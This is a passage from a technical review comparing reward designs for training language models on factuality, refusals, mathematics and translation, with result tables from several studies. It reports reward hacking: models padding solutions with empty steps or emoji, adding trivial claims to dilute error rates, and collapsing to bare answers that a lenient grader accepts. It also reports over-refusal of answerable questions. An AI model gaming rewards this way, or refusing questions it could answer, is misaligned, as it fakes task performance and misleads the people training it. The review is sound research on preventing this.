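An omission lowers recall but not precision, while a contradiction lowers both. The combined method gives precision and recall a quarter of the factual weight each, and gives the other half to the truthfulness score, which also covers claims outside the checklist. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B in percent, with precision before recall.

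| Factual rewards | FActScore | LongWiki | LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8 | 43.5 / 66.1 | 68.5 / 61.4 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 / 36.9 | 79.3 / 63.3 | 36.8 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 / 67.8 | 67.2 / 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Both | 61.2 | 55.2 / 68.1 | 70.4 / 77.6 | 94.6 |

The checklist alone increased content but barely changed accuracy. Combining it with the truthfulness score kept recall above its original level on both benchmarks and improved precision. But the combination lost much of the precision gain that the truthfulness score produced alone, so the checklist didn't remove the trade-off.

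Repeating a checklist fact or adding an unrelated one does not raise recall, so padding should be less rewarding than it is when the reward counts claims. But the truthfulness score is an average, so adding safe statements from outside the checklist can still raise it by reducing the share of doubtful ones. Responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training. The length penalty started only at 850 tokens, so it hardly affected this growth.

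Li, Wang and colleagues did not measure relevance or padding, but one of their published examples suggests that KLCF training can produce both useful detail and filler. When asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the wrong date of birth, Oxford college and American law school. After KLCF training, it got all three right. It also added passages that would fit many prominent lawyers, such as a remark that she often speaks at international forums, conferences and universities.

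KLCF had a modest advantage over rewarding FActScore plus a plain claim count. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, KLCF reached 66.8% recall on LongFact, compared with 65.2% for the alternative, and a FActScore of 55.7%, compared with 53.9%. The win rates differed more, at 79.3% and 70.3%. The checklist is limited to facts that the untrained model could already state, so it can teach the model to include those facts but can't reward an important fact missing from all eight samples.

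### Delaying the penalty in medical training

A reward for completeness can cause errors. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a medical model rewarded for meeting a list of criteria. Once the model met the common ones, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain a few more points, which increased the risk of false claims. Subtracting the share of false claims from the reward created two further problems. The model could shorten its answers or lower the share by adding true but unimportant statements.

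Their solution changes both the size of the penalty and how it counts claims. If $R$ is the score for meeting the medical criteria, from 0 to 1, and $h$ is the weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims, the total reward is

$$R - \lambda(R)\,h, \qquad \lambda(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(R-0.85)}}.$$

The penalty is almost zero when $R$ is 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and nearly full strength at 0.95. It therefore puts little pressure on a model to shorten its answers before it has learned to give complete ones. When errors are common, the gate can give a lower total reward to an answer that scores higher on the criteria. With $h$ at 0.3, an answer that scores 0.80 has a total reward of about 0.78, while one that scores 0.95 has a total reward of 0.65. This reversal can't happen when $h$ is below 0.08, which is about the highest average rate reached in the experiments.

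To discourage padding, Dou and colleagues group claims with nearly the same meaning and count each group once, so restating a fact no longer makes errors a smaller share of the total. They also weight each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which they intend as a measure of importance. This weighting does little to prevent padding with different trivial facts, which can still reduce the share of errors, because a trivial fact with a sentence to itself would receive close to full weight.

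They compared three versions on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against detailed criteria:

- **Medical criteria only** gave the highest score, about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 0.08.
- **A constant penalty** reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score.
- **The gated, weighted penalty** brought the hallucination rate down to about 0.035 with a HealthBench score of about 0.665.

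Fact-checking during training cut the final model's refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while its HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The model has 235 billion parameters, so this result extends the evidence well beyond small models. But Dou and colleagues do not report answer lengths, claim counts or any measure of padding. They infer from a lower HealthBench score that the constant penalty made the model too conservative, although poorer reasoning could also have lowered the score.

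### The reward for refusing

Trainers can also set the reward for refusing separately from the penalty for an error. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave short answers +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and tried four rewards for "I don't know". It trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table includes the threshold from the earlier formula. The model should answer when its chance of being right is above that threshold.

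| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model refused more often as the reward for refusing increased, as the formula predicts. Raising that reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20 percentage points and correct answers by less than 4. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1, so most of the additional refusals were on questions the model could have answered correctly.

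Wei and colleagues recommend a neutral reward of 0 for refusals because it gave the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. That measure also counts refusals as 0, which gives the model trained with that reward an advantage. If each refusal were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a refusal reward of +0.5 would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The right reward for refusing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

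The caution was largely selective. During training with the neutral reward, refusals became more common in groups of samples with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The trained model refused 84.5% of the time on questions that almost every method got wrong. It refused only 2.7% of mathematics problems, whereas a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge refused 91.3% of the same problems.

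Short answers leave little room for padding or partial omission. Wei and colleagues didn't measure padding. As noted earlier, assigning a reward value to refusals can't prevent partial omission in a long answer.

Refusing may also be easier to learn than answering correctly. In Wang and colleagues' training on short questions, MiMo's hallucination rate fell sharply within the first 40 steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly at first. Refusing also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, they included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, the model no longer recognised any of the unanswerable questions.

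## Experiments in mathematics and translation

Experiments in mathematics and translation give little sign that penalties alone shorten answers. Answers from some mathematics models did become drastically shorter, but in training that rewarded correct solutions. Both tasks constrain an answer in ways that most factual questions don't. A grader can check the result of a mathematics problem, so an empty solution counts as a failure, and the source text fixes most of a translation's content.

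### Rewards for each reasoning step

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a model with a reward for each reasoning step, and it padded its solutions with single words and emoji. This happened partly because of how they had trained the process reward model, which scored the steps. To label each step in a sample solution as correct or wrong, they had another model try eight times to finish the solution from that point, and they counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Step ready" can pass this test because the solution can still be finished correctly after it, so the labels don't distinguish useful steps from empty ones.

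Their Clip rule replaces a step's score $r$ with

$$\min(r - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, an opening step that scored 0.98 would get 0, and a filler step that scored 0.12 would get −0.78. No step can earn a positive reward, so the only positive reward left is the one for a correct final answer. Clip penalises filler only if the reward model scores it below the threshold. An unnecessary step that scores above it gets 0, so the rule doesn't discourage that kind of padding.

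The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first figure is its accuracy when it always picks the most likely token, and the second is its accuracy when it samples answers at random. Every trained version also received the reward for a correct final answer.

| Step rewards | Most likely answer (%) | Sampled answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9 | 16.8 |
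| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Unmodified, after one pass over the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Normalised, after two passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Normalised, after five passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Unmodified step rewards cut accuracy to less than half the untrained model's within one pass. Normalising them, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the drop, possibly because normalised step rewards can still favour padding.

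Clip is the closest of these versions to penalty-only feedback, and its accuracy was about the same as with no step rewards. A model that avoided penalties by barely attempting the problems would have scored much lower. Gao and colleagues plot solution length and step count only for the earlier versions, not for Clip or Delta, so milder shortening could have gone unnoticed. Both measures rose sharply with unmodified step rewards and changed little when the model got one score for the whole solution.

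The Clip and Delta rules were tested on solutions deliberately padded with lines such as "Step done" or a repeated step from the middle. Unmodified step rewards gave the padded solutions much higher returns than the originals. Under Clip, the return fell as the padding grew, and under Delta it stayed bounded. Two simpler remedies were less reliable. Deducting a penalty for each step still favoured all the padded versions, and dividing the rewards by the number of steps favoured solutions that repeated their last sentence often enough.

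The step rewards added little even when they did no harm. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only the final answer. These experiments show that positive step rewards can cause severe padding, but they do not show that a model needs such rewards to keep its solutions complete.

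### Training only on wrong solutions

Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that penalties alone can work. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B write eight solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. In one version, they discarded the correct solutions and gave every token of the wrong ones an advantage of −1. They switched off the usual normalisation, which would have turned a batch of identical penalties into zeros. Both the rewards and the advantages were therefore penalty-only. They used no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point.

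The experiments measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Each table cell below gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
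| Correct solutions only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Wrong solutions, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on wrong solutions came within two percentage points of the best result on every benchmark. With 256 attempts (Pass@256), it did better than PPO and GRPO on all three, but the margins are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem. The comparison with training on correct solutions is clearer. That training made the model's output less varied, and its Pass@256 fell below the untrained model's on all three benchmarks.

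The results for Qwen3-4B were similar. This model has a mode in which it writes out a long line of thought before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Training on wrong solutions alone brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with the mode on. Training only on correct solutions gave no improvement.

Zhu and colleagues do not report solution lengths. The accuracy figures rule out a collapse into empty or near-empty answers, but they don't show whether solutions became somewhat shorter or longer. Near-equal accuracy with and without the long chain of thought might mean that the trained model had started to write more reasoning in its ordinary answers.

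### Why these penalties don't reward silence

In the mathematics experiment, a correct solution scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1, and an empty solution counts as wrong. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem therefore has an expected score of −0.4 if it tries, but always scores −1 if it submits an empty page, a refusal or a vague remark. A checker that penalises only false claims gives those three responses 0, the best possible score.

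The two tasks appear to use the same reward values but different definitions of an error, which in mathematics includes leaving out the answer. Wei and colleagues found the same effect on factual questions when they penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers, though this approach suits short answers better than open-ended ones such as biographies.

Zhu and colleagues penalise every token of a wrong solution, including the end-of-answer token, and divide the penalty by the solution's length. Both choices should favour longer solutions, but this effect disappears when a trainer penalises only the wrong words.

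The model also needs a good alternative to its errors, because a penalty moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 97% in 256, so it could already produce correct answers to nearly all of them. A model that has never learned a company's founding year has no such alternative. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method relies on the strong mathematical knowledge of the Qwen models, and they tested no others.

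Even in this favourable setting, performance declined noticeably when training on penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. It did not decline when Zhu and colleagues also included correct solutions at a tenth of the weight. If 75% of solutions are correct, positive feedback averages only 0.075 per solution, compared with 0.25 for penalties. A small positive reward was therefore enough to stabilise training, even though it did not balance the penalties. This resembles the benefit of the small positive advantages in BALTO, although Zhu and colleagues were concerned with accuracy over a long run, not lost content.

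### Length rewards and collapse

Some researchers deliberately train reasoning models to write less, because long solutions cost more to generate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared several reward formulas for this purpose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 solutions. In their main comparison, a solution of length $\ell$ earned

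$$\begin{cases} 1 + 0.3\,(1-\ell/L) & \text{if correct},\\ -\beta\,(1-\ell/L) & \text{if wrong}, \end{cases}$$

plus a bonus for correct formatting, where $L$ is the maximum length. The first line gives a correct solution up to 0.3 extra for being short.

The effect of $\beta$ is less clear, because the printed formula does not match the explanation. Lee and colleagues describe the second line as a penalty on the length of wrong solutions, and their mathematical analysis uses a reward of $-\beta\ell$, which falls as a wrong solution gets longer. The printed formula instead penalises short wrong solutions more than long ones. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens, a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 6,000 tokens loses 0.027.

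The table below gives accuracy and average length on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It also includes four published formulas that Lee and colleagues used as baselines: accuracy only, a penalty on all length, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut. All results are from step 1,200, except the accuracy-only results, which are from step 1,000.

| Formula | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
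|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 88.8 | 4,091 |
| β = 0, first run | 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) | 0 | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) | 0 | 59.6 | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) | −0.01(1 − ℓ/L) | 65.8 | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) | −0.05(1 − ℓ/L) | 61.8 | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) | −0.10(1 − ℓ/L) | 66.2 | 1,453 |
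| Penalty on all length | 1 − 0.3ℓ/L | −0.3ℓ/L | 68.0 | 561 |
| GRPO-LEAD | exp(−ℓ/L) | −1 | 55.8 | 1,005 |
| ReCut | 1/ℓ | −1/ℓ | 65.6 | 943 |

In the worst cases, solutions shrank by about 90% and accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the length term for wrong solutions is the main cause, because every run with a positive $\beta$ collapsed. The evidence for this is weak, since one of the two runs with $\beta = 0$ also collapsed and each positive value had only one run. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of $\beta$, all three runs with a positive $\beta$ would still collapse one time in eight.

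The other formulas suggest a different cause. As printed, GRPO-LEAD's formula gives every wrong solution the same −1, and ReCut's penalises short wrong solutions more than long ones, yet the models trained with them both collapsed. Every formula whose model collapsed gives shorter correct solutions more reward. The accuracy-only formula doesn't, and the model trained with it cut its output length by 26% without losing accuracy.

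The solution lengths during training also fit the printed formula better than the explanation. Among the three runs with a positive $\beta$, the one with the largest $\beta$ had the longest solutions at every checkpoint, as a penalty on short wrong solutions should produce. However, the two runs with $\beta = 0$ differed so much that this result could be chance.

GRPO's normalisation helps explain why a small bonus for brevity can have such a large effect. When all 16 solutions to an easy problem are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Normalisation then gives the shorter ones a full-sized positive advantage, even if the difference in reward is a fraction of a point. The model can learn brevity on easy problems and carry it over to hard ones. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, however similar the lengths are. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages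 can grow without limit as the lengths become similar, but in their own two-solution example the advantages are always 1 and −1.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, keeps the brevity bonus for correct solutions but measures length against a moving average and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. It reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the untrained model used. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so some of the text it removed was probably useful.

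### Collapse after training on one problem

A model can also shorten its answers drastically when the reward contains no length term and no penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem at a time. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The model rarely solved one of the problems, a geometry question, but it sometimes wrote just the correct number, 40, with no working, and the grader accepted it.

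Training on this problem reduced the average response from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC problems and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench, a harder set. Length fell before accuracy did, so the study recommends monitoring length as an early sign of trouble.

GRPO can strongly reinforce a rare lucky answer. If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while each wrong one gets −0.38. The formula in this study also divides the advantage by answer length, so a correct bare answer of 20 tokens gains 0.13 per token, while a wrong solution of 500 tokens loses less than 0.001 per token. Training therefore rewards the shortcut of answering without reasoning much more per token than it penalizes failed attempts at reasoning.

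Training on a different hard problem instead raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.0% to 71.4%. The collapse happened because the reward accepted answers without reasoning and the model had found that shortcut on the training problem. Adding a positive reward for correct answers would not have helped, because the training already had one.

A fall in length after penalty-only training could therefore come from a brevity bonus or a lenient grader instead of the missing positive rewards.

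### Severity scores in translation

Translation offers a test closer to BALTO's, because the feedback applies to single words. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used an evaluation model, xCOMET, to mark the errors in a translation as minor, major or critical. They used a table, which they call a severity map, to turn each label into a reward for every token in the marked words, then trained the translation model on these rewards with PPO.

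The standard weights come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying translation errors. Correct words score 0 and errors score −1, −5 or −25 depending on severity, so the feedback is effectively penalty-only. Ramos and colleagues designed their own weights, which give correct words 8 and errors 4, 2 or 1, so even a critical error gets a positive score. They compared both sets of weights with three others on English-to-French translation, using NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters.

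| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | – | – | 45.6 | 67.6 | 86.0 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 45.7 | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 45.4 | 60.4 | 85.9 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 87.2 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 85.9 |
| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 82.2 |

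BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. COMET-22 is a trained model that estimates translation quality.

The penalty-only MQM map neither improved the translations much nor made them collapse. Ramos and colleagues' own map gave the best BLEU and COMET-22 scores, with a gain of 1.2 points on COMET-22 over fine-tuning. Both their map and the reversed MQM map reward correct words, but the reversed map did worst, so the positive reward alone may not explain the gain. The maps differ in the spacing of their values as well as in sign. A minor error scores 4 points below a correct word in their map, 1 point below in MQM and 20 points below in reversed MQM. Ramos and colleagues attribute the differences in results to this spacing and argue that gradual steps make learning more stable. Adding 8 to every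 MQM value would test the positive reward directly, because the gaps between the values would stay the same.

Translation length and the number of omissions are not reported, but BLEU offers some indirect evidence. It penalizes translations that are shorter than the references. If the translations were 10% shorter, this penalty alone would lower the score by about a tenth, or between four and five points. BLEU stayed level under the MQM map, so a large loss of length is unlikely. Extra words would also lower BLEU, because few of them would match the reference, so the rise under the all-positive map is evidence against heavy padding.

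The chrF scores are harder to interpret. They fell by about seven points under every map, including the all-positive one, so a lack of positive rewards can't be the reason. When Ramos and colleagues trained with their own map, chrF also fell for French to English but barely changed in either direction between English and German. They suggest that optimising for whole tokens may have reduced character-level accuracy.

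The reversed version of Ramos and colleagues' own map is the hardest test of the stopping argument. It deducts a point even for a correct token, so a perfect 25-token translation totals −25 and an empty one would score far higher. PPO accounts for later rewards, so it could have learned to stop early, but BLEU rose slightly compared with fine-tuning. The all-positive map favors longer translations, since every added token earns at least 1, yet it caused no obvious padding. Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's limit on probability changes reduces this bias towards length. But that limit only makes each update smaller and doesn't change which translation has the highest total.

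The all-positive map showed no sign of harming long translations in human evaluation. Two professional translators rated output from Tower, a larger translation model, on source texts of varying length. Translations averaged 82.6 out of 100 after training with token-level rewards, 2.3 points more than after training with one score per translation, and the gain was larger for longer texts. The two methods scored about the same with NLLB on an earlier set of shorter texts. The translators did not rate output from training with the penalty-only map.

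### What a source sentence fixes

In translation, the source sentence limits padding because a checker can mark added words as errors when they correspond to nothing in the source. But in a biography, a true but trivial sentence counts as correct, so it earns the reward if each correct sentence receives a fixed positive amount.

Omissions are harder to penalise word by word. If a French translation of "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote" leaves out "on Tuesday", every word in it may still be correct, and the missing words have no tokens to penalise. The rewards in a severity map therefore protect only weakly against shortening, unless the checker marks the words around the gap.

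Most of the protection against early stopping in translation probably comes from the model's earlier training. The model has learned from many sentence pairs in which the translation ends only after covering the whole source, so it is very unlikely to produce the end-of-answer token before that point. PPO can reinforce early stopping only if the model sometimes stops early. A question about an annual report gives much weaker guidance about length. The report limits what a model can truthfully say but not how many of its facts belong in the answer, so an answer could naturally end after two sentences or after a full page.
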